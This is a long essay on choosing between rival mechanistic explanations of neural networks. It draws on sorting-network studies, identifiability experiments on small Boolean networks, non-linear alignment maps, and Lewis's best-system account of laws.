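# Choosing between mechanistic explanations of a neural network that fit the same evidence: simplicity, unification and other virtues

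## Rival explanations of the same network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A mechanistic explanation describes the steps a network takes from input to output and where in the network each step happens. Two explanations of the same network can fit the same observations but describe different steps. Researchers then need another reason to prefer one, and the usual candidate is simplicity.

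Sorting algorithms, for example, all return identical outputs for identical inputs and differ only in their intermediate states, as Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point out in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022). Insertion sort works through a list from left to right and puts each number in its place among the numbers it has already passed. They trace it on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, which becomes 2, 5, 4, 3, 1; then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1; then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1; and finally 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Bubble sort sweeps along the list and swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, so each sweep moves the largest remaining number into its final place. On the same list, its four sweeps give 2, 4, 3, 1, 5; then 2, 3, 1, 4, 5; then 2, 1, 3, 4, 5; and finally 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

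If a neural network sorts lists without error, one researcher might think it runs insertion sort and another that it runs bubble sort. Both algorithms produce the same sorted lists, so the evidence for choosing between them has to come from inside the network.

### Networks and interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear steps in between. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate results for a particular input. The transformer, the design behind current language models, passes a sequence of tokens (pieces of text, or single numbers in a sorting task) through layers. An attention layer moves information between positions in the sequence and may contain several heads that do this in parallel with separate weights. An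 MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the activations at each position separately.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations and uses later on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) stress in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that features are generally neither single neurons nor single weights, so researchers have to posit them. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph that, according to some explanation, produces a given behaviour. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) describe a circuit in a transformer with a single attention layer that they trained to sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. To produce the next number, the network gives most attention to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last one it produced, and copies that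 number to the output. Its two heads divided this work differently depending on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the training lists. In some runs each head handled its own range of numbers, while in others one head copied numbers and the other suppressed copying.

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a set of candidate features, only a few of which are active on any input. A transcoder is a similar tool that predicts a layer's output from its input. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) stresses that a sparse autoencoder models what the activations represent, whereas a transcoder models the computation and can produce the right output without following the same steps as the layer it replaces. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the steps match as well as the outputs.

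An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's internal state. In the basic kind, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls a hard intervention, a constant replaces the rule that computes a variable. Ablation removes a component, often by setting its output to zero.

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the base input but replaces the activations in one chosen part with those it would have on the source input. The researcher then makes the matching change in the proposed algorithm, setting one of its variables to the value it would take on the source input. A mapping translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and so determines which part of the network matches which variable. Suppose the base list is 8, 3, 5 and the source list is 9, 2, 6. If the chosen activations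 hold the next number to write, the network should now begin its output with 2 instead of 3. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses the term interchange intervention accuracy for the proportion of these paired changes after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

### Three grades of empirical equivalence

Two explanations are empirically equivalent when they fit a given body of evidence equally well. The evidence can be the network's outputs on tested inputs, its outputs on all possible inputs, or its responses to a given set of interventions. Two explanations can be equivalent on one of these but not on another.

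In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to sort lists of 16 different numbers, varying the initial random weights. The trained networks sorted new random lists perfectly. The team then ablated the second attention layer. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while accuracy in the others fell to about zero, with hardly any networks in between.

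The team calls the networks that survive the ablation single-stage. Attention in these networks narrows the next number to a handful of candidates, and the team hypothesises that the MLP layers select among them. The networks that need both attention layers are two-stage. Their first attention layer seems to supply an upper bound on the next number, and the second searches between the current number and that bound. At typical gaps between numbers, the second layer gives most attention to the correct next number about 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent for the first.

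Anyone given one of these networks and its results on random lists would have two explanations that fit every result. The explanations make different predictions on some other inputs, because single-stage networks make mistakes on runs of consecutive integers. Among networks trained on lists of 32 numbers, the two-stage ones reached an accuracy of 1.00 on a fully consecutive list and the single-stage ones reached 0.89. The expected frequency of such a list in training was about 10⁻³⁹, so ordinary random testing would never have produced one. Lists much longer than those in training also distinguish the two types, because small gaps become common there.

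Insertion sort and bubble sort are provably equivalent on all inputs. Equivalence on all inputs is much harder to establish for a trained network. There are roughly 2 × 10³³ sequences of 16 different numbers from 1 to 128, far too many to test one by one.

Yet the two textbook procedures respond differently to an intervention. Suppose each completes its first round on 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, and its working list is then reset to the original before the three remaining rounds. Insertion sort relies on the first two numbers already being in order, so it ends with 1, 5, 2, 3, 4. Bubble sort relies on the largest number already being last, so it ends with 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. A researcher who knew which activations in a network held the working list, and could reset them in this way, could tell the two procedures apart by their mistakes.

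Whether two explanations can be told apart depends on which interventions are allowed. If the researcher may only overwrite the list before the first round, the change amounts to a new input and both procedures sort it. The same is true of the networks of Gatmiry and colleagues. Ablating the first attention layer brings accuracy to zero in every network, single-stage or two-stage, so that experiment cannot distinguish the explanations. Ablating the second layer does distinguish them, though the two-stage networks do not all respond alike. When the next number is only one higher than the current one, most two-stage networks still find it without the second attention layer, but a minority do not.

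Olah suggests that if sorting algorithms had to match in their memory state after every computational step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. This is plausible, but it depends on what the researcher counts as a step. Suppose that insertion sort moves each number into place by exchanging neighbours, and that the researcher records the list after every exchange. On 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the two procedures then produce the same first three lists and differ only at the fourth exchange. If the researcher instead records the list after each round, they differ from the first round. In a network, the memory state consists of activations, and the researcher must choose a mapping before comparing them with an algorithm's working list. Experiments are needed to find out how many rival circuits and mappings survive the tests that researchers use.

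### The difference from physics

Philosophers of science discuss a similar problem in physics, where rival theories may predict the same measurements but disagree about things that no instrument can detect. A neural network has no such unobservable parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers know a network's weights and architecture and can observe its activations exactly, repeat experiments perfectly and intervene at any point. They compare these researchers to a physicist who knows the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can manipulate each atom at will. Geiger and colleagues likewise hold that researchers already have every causal fact about a network at the level of weights and activation functions, but do not understand the higher-level principles behind its behaviour.

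The dispute between rival explanations is therefore about abstraction. Both researchers in the sorting example can read the same weights and activations and agree on every number. They disagree about which variables and steps describe the network's computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken features to subatomic particles, arguing that researchers must posit both to explain what they see. The likeness holds only partly, because once a researcher has defined a feature as a function of the activations, a rival can calculate its value on any input. The two may still disagree about whether that feature belongs in the description of the computation.

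A researcher with full access to a network can run any input and make any intervention, but cannot try them all. Some disputes about abstraction therefore last only because nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle them. Others would remain even after every experiment in the stated set had been run.

### Why fit cannot be the only standard

For any network and any input, a researcher can always explain the output by writing out every multiplication, sum and intermediate result the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this complete trace the straightforward explanation and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network returns that output for that input.

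The trace has no errors, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. Even the small sorting network of Urdshals and Urdshals has 36,864 weights in the main matrices of its attention layer, going by the dimensions they report, and the trace repeats the multiplications by these weights at every position in the list. A reader would learn more about how the network sorts from the sentence "find the smallest number above the last one and copy it" than from pages of those multiplications, although the sentence omits much of what the network does.

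A trace covers a single input, but we can easily extend it by treating the full set of weights, together with the rule for running them, as the explanation. This explanation agrees with the network on every input and under every intervention because it is a copy of the network.

Stricter notions of fit do not rule out the trace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate activations also match the network's at each layer. The trace matches these activations exactly, so a researcher who ranked explanations by fit alone would have to put it first or tied for first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject it as a good explanation on grounds other than fit, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

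Fit is also not enough to choose between explanations that people can read. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case that Wu and colleagues noticed in 2024. Chughtai and colleagues, and later Stander and colleagues, analysed the same algorithmic task and explained the same model. Both explanations appeared valid, but their mechanisms were inconsistent with each other. Without criteria for choosing between such explanations, researchers can suspend judgement or fall back on personal preference.

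A super-empirical virtue is a merit of an explanation other than its fit to the evidence. Examples include simplicity and unification, which is the ability to connect many observations under one account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish empirical virtues, which they define in relation to observed data, from theoretical virtues, which do not depend on any data. But they call a property a virtue only if it reliably indicates truth. The broader definition doesn't require this, since an explanation can be valued for its simplicity and still be wrong about the network.

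When the evidence does not settle which explanation is right, researchers need to decide which virtues to use in choosing one and how to measure them. They also need to ask whether the explanation they choose describes the mechanism that the network implements. On the evidential reading, the mechanism does not depend on how anyone describes it, and simplicity is a sign of which mechanism is there. On the constitutive reading, something is the mechanism because it is part of the simplest good description.

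In the sorting networks, how well simplicity served as evidence for a mechanism depended on the training set-up. A single-stage mechanism uses fewer parts, so a researcher who had seen only the results on random lists might prefer it as the simpler account. When Gatmiry and colleagues started both layers with random weights of the same scale, 26 per cent of the networks were two-stage, so that guess would have been right about three times in four. When they raised the initial scale of the second layer from 0.01 to 0.013, every network was two-stage and the guess would always have been wrong. The results on random lists looked the same under both set-ups.

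On the constitutive reading, those networks still have two stages, because a good description has to fit the ablation result, and a single-stage description does not fit it. The two readings differ on what simplicity has achieved only where rival descriptions fit all the evidence, including the results of interventions.

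## What tests of a network leave undecided

Rival explanations that fit the results of interventions are easy to find in a network small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and counted the explanations that passed the usual tests. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation identifiable when it is the only one that passes a method's tests.

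### Two tests of a mapping

A mapping from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables is consistent if translating the activations and then computing the algorithm's next step gives the same result as letting the network compute its next step and then translating. In symbols, τ(N(h)) = A(τ(h)), where h is the activations, τ the mapping, N the network's step and A the algorithm's step. Suppose two neurons stand for "at least one input is 1" and "the inputs are not both 1", and the algorithm combines these values with AND. Whenever both neurons translate to 1, the neuron matched to the AND step must also translate to 1.

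For this check, Méloux and colleagues used only activations from ordinary runs of their networks, but interchange intervention accuracy depends on states that mix two runs. They calculated it for each variable as the share of matching outputs over all pairs of a base input and a source input. There are n² pairs for n possible inputs, so a function of two Boolean inputs, which has four possible inputs, has 16 pairs. For larger networks, researchers sample pairs at random.

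Researchers use these tests in two ways. Some first look for a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs by itself, then interpret the circuit's neurons. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for places where its variables might be. Méloux and colleagues tried both, judging interpretations of circuits by consistency and candidate algorithms by interchange intervention accuracy.

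### Counting explanations of small networks

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team listed every circuit connecting the inputs to the output and ran each one as a separate network, with everything outside it deleted. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly. The team then searched for consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried only two candidates. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, and together the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways.

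A second XOR network of the same size has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One of its circuits shows how such numbers arise. It contains a neuron that is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1 and least active when both are 1. A researcher has to choose a threshold above which an activation counts as 1. If the threshold is below the middle level, the neuron computes NAND, which returns 0 only when both inputs are 1. If it is above the middle level, the neuron computes NOR, which returns 1 only when both inputs are 0. Both readings are consistent, and each allows several readings of the next layer, so this circuit alone has 24 interpretations.

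For the same network, the team tested all 56 formulas for XOR that they could build from AND, OR and negation within three layers. Four formulas reached perfect accuracy, in twelve locations altogether. One of the four formulas is "at least one input is 1, and the inputs are not both 1". Its first half fits either the first or the third neuron of the first hidden layer, while its second half fits only the second neuron.

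Other networks trained on logic gates gave similar results. The averages per network were:

| | Trained on clean inputs | Trained on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| Causally aligned algorithms | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| Locations per algorithm | 2.84 | 3.05 |

Noise in training nearly halved the number of circuits, but each one could be interpreted in more ways. The noise did not significantly change the number of algorithms or their locations.

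Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the team examined only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

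Training changed the counts less. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, but the decline stopped at about four gates. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of aligned algorithms but did not change the number of locations per algorithm. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

Complete enumeration is impossible in a large network, so Méloux and colleagues could only look for counterexamples there. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons each, followed by three layers of three neurons each, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The small final part contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the first part contains any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. This result is suggestive, but it isn't direct evidence about language models, which have a different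 design and far more varied tasks.

### What better interventions would remove

Some of these rivals would fail a further experiment. In two of the 24 interpretations that agree about every neuron except the output, the output's meaning depends on the two neurons in the second hidden layer, P and Q. The output means "P is 0" in one interpretation and "P is 0 and Q is 1" in the other. The two agree on all four inputs because Q is 1 whenever P is 0. On the input 1, 1, P is 1 and Q is 0. If an experimenter runs the circuit on that input but replaces P's activation with the one it has on the input 0, 1, both neurons are 0. The first interpretation then predicts an output of 1, and the second predicts 0.

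The two locations for "at least one input is 1" also look weaker under further testing. An explanation that places this variable in the first neuron leaves out the third, but the third passes the same interchange test, so replacing its activation alone changes the output on some inputs. Neither this explanation nor the one that uses the third neuron is right if it is meant to be complete. Méloux and colleagues recommend a stricter standard of this kind, under which an explanation must account for all of a network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They counted explanations using the weaker tests, so the number that would meet the stricter standard is unknown.

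Better interventions cannot distinguish between explanations that differ only in their labels. Of the four formulas that fitted the second network, one is "at least one input is 1, and not both", and another is "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is". These are logically equivalent, and they use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas form a similar pair.

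Pluralists in the philosophy of science expect several explanations to coexist when they serve different purposes or describe a system at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by fixing the purpose and the method of simplification. They count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This standard is too broad because it includes explanations that differ only by swapped labels, where no fact about the network could make one formula right and the other wrong. The totals therefore overstate the disagreement somewhat, although explanations that disagree about which neurons matter differ in more than their labels.

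### Useful explanations and classes of explanations

A pragmatist can accept several explanations as long as each helps people to predict or control the network, a view with roots in Bas van Fraassen's philosophy of science. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a dispute about interventions on activations. Makelov and colleagues had warned that such an intervention might change the output through a normally dormant pathway, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still predicted and controlled the network's behaviour. This reply is adequate for someone who wants to control the tested behaviour, but it helps less with predicting the effect of an untried change. The two readings of P and Q, for example, are equally useful until somebody replaces P.

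Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one of the competing explanations in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers state the quantity that would answer their question, the interventions that bear on it and the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. A quantity is identifiable if it is the same for every hypothesis within a class and differs between classes. The twelve mappings for the second XOR network differ in where they place the test for "at least one input is 1", but all twelve place the test for "both inputs are 1", or its negation, in the second neuron of the first hidden layer. A researcher could report this shared placement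 as a finding, relative to the candidates and interventions tested, and leave the rest open.

Joshi and colleagues discuss how language models refuse harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse, a researcher can conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing those activations makes the model refuse, the researcher can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer holds the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new ways of tricking the model. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

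Their proposal helps researchers state their claims more honestly, but it doesn't reduce the number of rival explanations. It also requires researchers to know what those rivals are, and nobody can list them for a large network the way Méloux and colleagues did for a small one.

### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1988, arguing that even a rock implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. Suppose an automaton passes through the states A, B, A, B while the atoms in a rock pass through four different arrangements. If we call the first and third arrangements A, and the second and fourth B, the rock's changes match the automaton's exactly, but only because of how we chose the names.

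Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that such triviality arguments exploit a weak requirement. The requirement is only that the transitions agree under some mapping from physical states to the states of a model. John Searle made another such argument in 1992.

David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must support counterfactuals. The rock matches the automaton on a single course of events, but the mapping gives no reason to think the rock would have followed the rules from a different starting state. He also replaced the automaton's single state with a combination of components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the causal relations between those parts must match the relations between the components.

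Interchange interventions test much of this demand experimentally. Putnam's rock cannot pass such a test under a mapping based on a single course of events. A network may still pass too easily, because the researcher also chooses the mapping.

### Mappings of unlimited complexity

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that interchange interventions lose their value as evidence when mappings can be arbitrarily complex. Each mapping it studies begins with an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. To intervene on a variable, the researcher replaces its coordinates with values from a source run and converts the result back into activations. Most researchers allow only linear alignment maps, such as rotations,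 although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

Their theorem concerns any algorithm and any network that satisfy five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
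- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some alignment map makes the algorithm match the network perfectly for every intervention whose values come from actual inputs or from earlier interventions of the same kind. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions realistic. They prove, for example, that transformers with random initial weights almost surely represent different inputs differently, provided that weights and activations are exact real numbers. They concede that the assumption about outputs may fail because a final layer is limited in what it can express.

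The proof builds the map layer by layer. Only countably many activation vectors can arise in a layer, so each one can be encoded as a single real number. Sutter and colleagues choose a map that puts such a code into every new coordinate. Any one coordinate then determines the whole vector, and therefore the value that each variable in the algorithm should have.

When the researcher replaces one coordinate, that coordinate encodes the source run while the others still encode the base run. No ordinary run produces this mixture. It contains enough information to determine the algorithm's output after the intervention, and the map can convert it into any activation vector that ordinary runs don't use. Sutter and colleagues choose a vector that makes the network produce the required output, and one is always available because there are uncountably many.

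In effect, the map contains a look-up table of the right answers. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting and note that the theorem does not establish that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. Geiger and colleagues regard the result as a stronger triviality argument than the older ones because it holds even for mappings that respect counterfactuals and divide the system into components.

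### Experiments on trained and untrained models

Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps to see how much of this happens in practice. In their first task, a network sees four items and must judge whether the first pair has the same relation, equal or unequal, as the second pair. They trained a small network to solve this almost perfectly and tested three algorithms against it. The first algorithm computes both relations and then compares them. The second computes only the first relation, then finds the answer in a single step. The third copies the first item and does everything else in a single step.

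With linear maps, accuracy for the first two algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the intermediate relations are easier to find earlier in the network. With a powerful non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the relations were. Accuracy for the copying algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained. Geiger and colleagues note that the maps guaranteed by the theorem were hard to learn, but on this task the difficulty affected only one of the three algorithms.

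The most telling results come from models that cannot do the task. On the same-or-different task, a non-linear map reached over 80 per cent accuracy with a network whose weights were still random. The team then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences in which, for instance, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names.

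Of the four model sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. But non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A model with random weights has learned nothing about names or gifts, so the ability must have come from training the map. A high interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence about a network unless the researcher also knows how much of that accuracy comes from the map. Testing the same type of map on an untrained network is one way to find out.

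### Limits on the mapping

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Powerful maps can align a network with almost anything, but linear maps miss any variable that the network stores in a non-linear form. Geiger and colleagues cite an example from Csordás and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's size.

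*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can pick out parasitic features, which link causally unrelated parts of a network so that together they imitate the variable the researcher had in mind. More expressive maps made such errors more likely. In one grammatical task, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations failed to recover meaningful variables in tasks that needed more expressive maps.

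Sutter and colleagues found that testing a map on new inputs is a more promising check. A map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set. It had learned something about the particular names rather than a general variable for their order. The check is only partial, because the maps did generalize to new examples that resembled the training examples.

Geiger and colleagues centre their reply on generalisation. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm even under a very complicated translation, because the translation still shows how to control the network. But they deny that every such implementation explains much, because a good explanation should help predict what the system will do on new inputs and after further training. They expect such predictions to succeed when the mapping uses variables the system itself uses, and to fail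 when the mapping is foreign to it.

This reply gives researchers a reason to prefer some mappings but does not pick out a single best one. Two mappings may generalise equally well to every input tested. Their translations may also be useful over different ranges of tasks. Geiger and colleagues accept that the right restrictions on mappings may vary between systems and tasks.

### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

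Researchers may be able to show that two networks compute in the same way without deciding how to describe what they do. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by changing components that play no part in the behaviour. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. The resulting score is near 1 when this comparison cannot tell the networks apart and near 0 when it nearly always can.

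Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms directly into transformers, four that sort the list first and two that count its members, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against one another, while sorting algorithms scored 0.01 against counting algorithms, so the score reflects both the family an algorithm belongs to and its details.

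Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing sentences with the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high with particular GPT-2 models.

A researcher could use this method to transfer findings from a small model to a large one. It would not help the researcher choose between two descriptions of the small model, and any mistake about that model's mechanism would transfer as well. The method also measures similarity by linear transformations and requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so it relies on some of the assumptions in dispute.

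### Three kinds of surviving disagreement

Some competing explanations may fit the existing evidence equally well but predict different behaviour on new inputs, so a new test can separate them. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can say whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. Once the child can tell up from down, the skill should extend to shapes and arrows if the child compares relations in general, but not if the child has learned something specific to faces. Similarly, a test on unfamiliar names can distinguish an alignment map that works only for familiar names from one that works more generally.

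Other disagreements appear only under interventions. For example, two circuits might both solve the same-or-different task on four inputs. One has a node for whether the first pair matches and a node for whether the second pair matches, and its output compares the two. The other also has a node for whether the first pair matches, but a separate node computes the whole answer from the four inputs, and the output copies that node. The circuits give the same output on every input, but overwriting the node for the first pair can change the output only in the circuit that compares the pairs.

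Geiger and colleagues show that an invertible translation turns the copying circuit into the comparing one. To imitate a change to the first pair's node in the comparing circuit, a researcher fixes that node in the copying circuit and rewrites the rule that computes the other node's value. If researchers may rewrite rules in this way, the copying circuit also implements the comparing algorithm, but if they may only overwrite values, the experiment distinguishes the circuits.

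A third group of disagreements concerns only the level or wording of a description. The XOR formulas with swapped labels belong here. So do the statements that a network sorts its list and that it sorts by a particular method, since the first is true whenever the second is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the fact that an abstraction of a model carries over to any version of the model produced by an invertible translation, as long as the interventions are translated along with the states. No experiment on the network can favour one such version over another, because each predicts the same results in its own terms.

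It may be unclear whether interventions could settle a dispute or whether it is only about wording. The comparing and copying circuits are different mechanisms if researchers allow only direct changes to their nodes, but two descriptions of one mechanism if they allow every invertible translation. Researchers cannot decide which translations to allow by running more experiments. They need a further standard, such as one that penalizes explanations that need complex mappings.

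## Lewis's best-system account and its use for networks

Many generalisations are true without being laws of nature. There is presumably no solid sphere of gold or enriched uranium a kilometre wide anywhere in the universe. The lack of gold spheres is an accident, but the lack of uranium ones follows from physics, because that much uranium would explode before it could be assembled. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that a generalisation is a law if it belongs to the best overall description of the world, and simplicity is one of the things that make a description good. His account is useful for explaining neural networks because it offers a way to choose among descriptions that are all true.

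### Laws as parts of the best system

Lewis set out the account in *Counterfactuals* (1973) and revised it in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and "Humean Supervenience Debugged" (1994). *Dynamic Humeanism* (Hicks 2016) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought of laws as the fewest and simplest assumptions that would yield the whole order of nature. In 1928, Frank Ramsey added that people would want to organise their knowledge into a deductive system even if they knew everything.

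In *Accept no substitutes*, Sider presents the account as a competition between systems. A system is a set of true sentences that includes everything that follows from them. It is simple if a short list of axioms is enough to derive the rest, and strong if it contains a lot of information about the world. For example, a system whose only axiom is "Everything is identical to itself" is simple but very weak, while one that lists the value of every physical field at every point in space and time is strong but far too long to be simple. The laws are the generalisations in the system that best balances simplicity and strength.

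*Best Systems in Lawless Worlds* (2025) compares this to a book that God writes in two parts, with general axioms in Part A and particular facts in Part B. An axiom is worth including if it makes entries in Part B redundant. For example, "All copper conducts electricity" takes one line and replaces a separate entry for every piece of copper.

Some laws give only chances, so Lewis added a further merit called fit. *Better Best Systems and the Issue of CP-Laws* (Schrenk, 2014) explains fit as how probable the system makes the actual world. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. A system that gives heads a chance of 0.5 assigns the exact sequence a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. A system that gives heads a chance of 0.7 assigns it 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022, and so fits better. A system that lists every toss fits perfectly but is less simple.

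### Why simplicity needs a privileged language

The length of a system's axioms depends on the vocabulary. Lewis used an invented predicate, F, to show how serious this problem is. F is true of all and only the things in the actual world. If a possible world differs from ours in any way, nothing in it is F. A system could then have "everything is F" as its only axiom.

This axiom could hardly be shorter. Lewis measured a system's strength by how many possible worlds it rules out, and this axiom rules out every world except ours, so it is as strong as any system can be. It therefore counts as the best system. Every truth about our world holds wherever the axiom holds, so every true generalisation becomes a law, including the one about gold spheres.

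F counts as a property on Lewis's view, because he held that for any set of actual and possible objects there is the property of belonging to that set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains. He therefore needed a reason to exclude F. He proposed that a few properties are perfectly natural, and that every basic predicate in a competing system must refer to one of these. Sider describes them as the fundamental properties, whose distribution makes up the fundamental facts about the world. Mass and charge are plausible examples. Expressing "everything is F" in these terms would require writing out the entire history of the universe, so the axiom would no longer be simple.

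*Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws* (2014) tries to do without natural properties by treating simplicity as compression, but this raises questions about which language to choose.

### Ties, human standards and hidden properties

In 1983 Lewis answered that if several systems tie for best, a regularity is a law only if all of them contain it. This rule covers exact ties, but a small change in the weight given to simplicity might also change which system wins. Hicks adds that strength itself is hard to compare, because any two systems each rule out infinitely many worlds. One system is stronger than another if it rules out all the same worlds and more, but otherwise we need a way to measure sets of worlds.

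Lewis hoped that one system would turn out to be best by every reasonable standard. Schrenk is not troubled by the possibility that none is, because he thinks a messier world, which is less likely to have a best system, is also less likely to have laws.

The standards of simplicity and strength might also depend on us rather than on the world. Sider points out that if we define laws by the standards that physics departments used in 2025, there would have been no laws without physics departments. Giving those standards their own name doesn't help much, since another community could use different standards and mean something else by "law". He compares this to subcultures in Brooklyn that each use "cool song" for whatever suits their taste. He accepts Lewis's reply that if nature is kind, all the admissible standards pick out the same laws. But this reply makes laws objective only if the standards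 do agree.

Some philosophers instead accept that human interests shape the standards. Toby Friend notes that knowing the laws lets people predict, manipulate and build things, and that recent work on Lewis's account focuses more on this practical value.

In 1989 Bas van Fraassen pressed a separate worry, that scientists might find the best system in their own vocabulary without knowing whether its terms refer to natural properties. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender illustrate this with the Eightfold Way, in which Murray Gell-Mann and others arranged certain particles into groups of eight and posited fractional charges. Even if Gell-Mann had every relevant fact and reasoned perfectly, fractional charge might not be perfectly natural, so on Lewis's account his theory might not be a law.

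Sider replies that anyone who believes in a world independent of our theories already accepts that the best scientific methods can mislead. He also doubts that the example works. If fractional charge has a fairly short definition in natural terms, scientists could put this definition into the theory and get a system that is nearly as simple and just as strong. Similarly, if position and time were fundamental but acceleration was not, they could replace the acceleration a in Newton's equation F = ma with the second derivative of position with respect to time. If fractional charge could only be defined in an enormously complicated way, the term might not refer to anything, like "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

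### Laws for chosen kinds and laws with exceptions

Cohen and Callender do without natural properties in *A better best system account of lawhood* (2009). They want an account that does not compare simplicity and strength across systems, makes laws knowable, and allows for laws in special sciences such as biology. Schrenk, who developed a similar theory independently, describes a separate competition for each vocabulary, so a system in the language of chemistry does not compete with one in the language of biology.

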